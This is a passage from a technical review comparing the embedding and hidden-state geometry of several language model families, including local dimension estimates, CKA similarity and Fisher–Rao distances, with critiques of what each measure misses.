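Lee and colleagues also estimated a local dimension by applying PCA to each token's 1,200 nearest neighbours and counting the directions needed to explain 95% of the variance. The estimates for 500 tokens correlated well between models of the same family for GPT-2 and Llama 3, but not for Gemma 2. Tokens with low estimates tended to have neighbours related in meaning. In GPT-2 medium, for example, the estimate was 508 for "56", whose neighbours are other numbers, and 635 for the fragment "oit".

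The researchers take these values as evidence that the embeddings lie near a manifold of lower dimension. However, random points from a Gaussian cloud, which has no lower-dimensional manifold, gave 611, close to the values for most of the reported tokens. The result is stronger evidence for a shared ranking of neighbourhoods than for a shared low dimension. It also comes only from models within the same family, which probably shared much of their training data.

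### Overall similarity across model families

Hu and colleagues compared 23 models from six families, with 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. They used centred kernel alignment (CKA), which tabulates the similarity of every pair of points in each of two models and measures how closely the two tables match. A score of 1 means the arrangements are the same apart from rotation and overall scale. Most pairs of models scored above 0.7 at matching depths, with a small drop near the last layers.

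One of these comparisons comes closest to local geometry. For each of 40 words, Hu and colleagues collected 100 Wikipedia excerpts and compared the word's cloud of hidden states across models. Most scores were again above 0.7, so the models largely agree on which uses of a word are similar. The researchers could also partly predict the displacements of new words in Llama, Ministral and Gemma. They used only the similarities between displacements in Qwen2.5-7B, and these gave better predictions than shuffled similarities.

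CKA does not measure whether a point cloud is smooth. If one model arranged its hidden states on a circle and another on a regular 100-sided polygon, the score would be almost exactly 1, although the polygon has corners. Large differences between points dominate the score, so fine structure inside a neighbourhood barely affects it.

Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, compared ten models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, including some that are not transformers. The main comparison is between the probabilities that each model gives for the next token. The Fisher–Rao distance between two sets of probabilities p and q is

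2 arccos(Σ √(pᵢqᵢ)),

which is 0 if they are identical and π if they have no possible tokens in common. For the same collection of texts, the ranking of these distances had an average correlation of 0.88 between models. For distances between hidden states, the correlation was 0.62 in the middle layers and 0.61 in the last.

These figures also describe overall distances. Among 1,000 texts, a text's ten nearest neighbours account for only 1% of its distances to the others, so two models could place almost entirely different texts close together and still have a high rank correlation. Picozzi measures local geometry within individual models by predicting how much a small change in a hidden state alters the output, but the figures of 0.88 and 0.62 are not based on those measurements.

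Picozzi also explains why hidden-state distances may differ even between models that behave identically. Suppose one layer multiplies a coordinate by 100 and the next layer divides it by 100 before using it. The output does not change, but points that differ in that coordinate move much farther apart, so many get new neighbours. Curvature and reach change too. The true local dimension and the order of smoothness stay the same, because an invertible linear map turns a smooth manifold into another of the same dimension and smoothness. But comparing estimated dimensions can still mislead, because stretching one direction can change the estimates from a finite sample, as it did for the thin ribbon.
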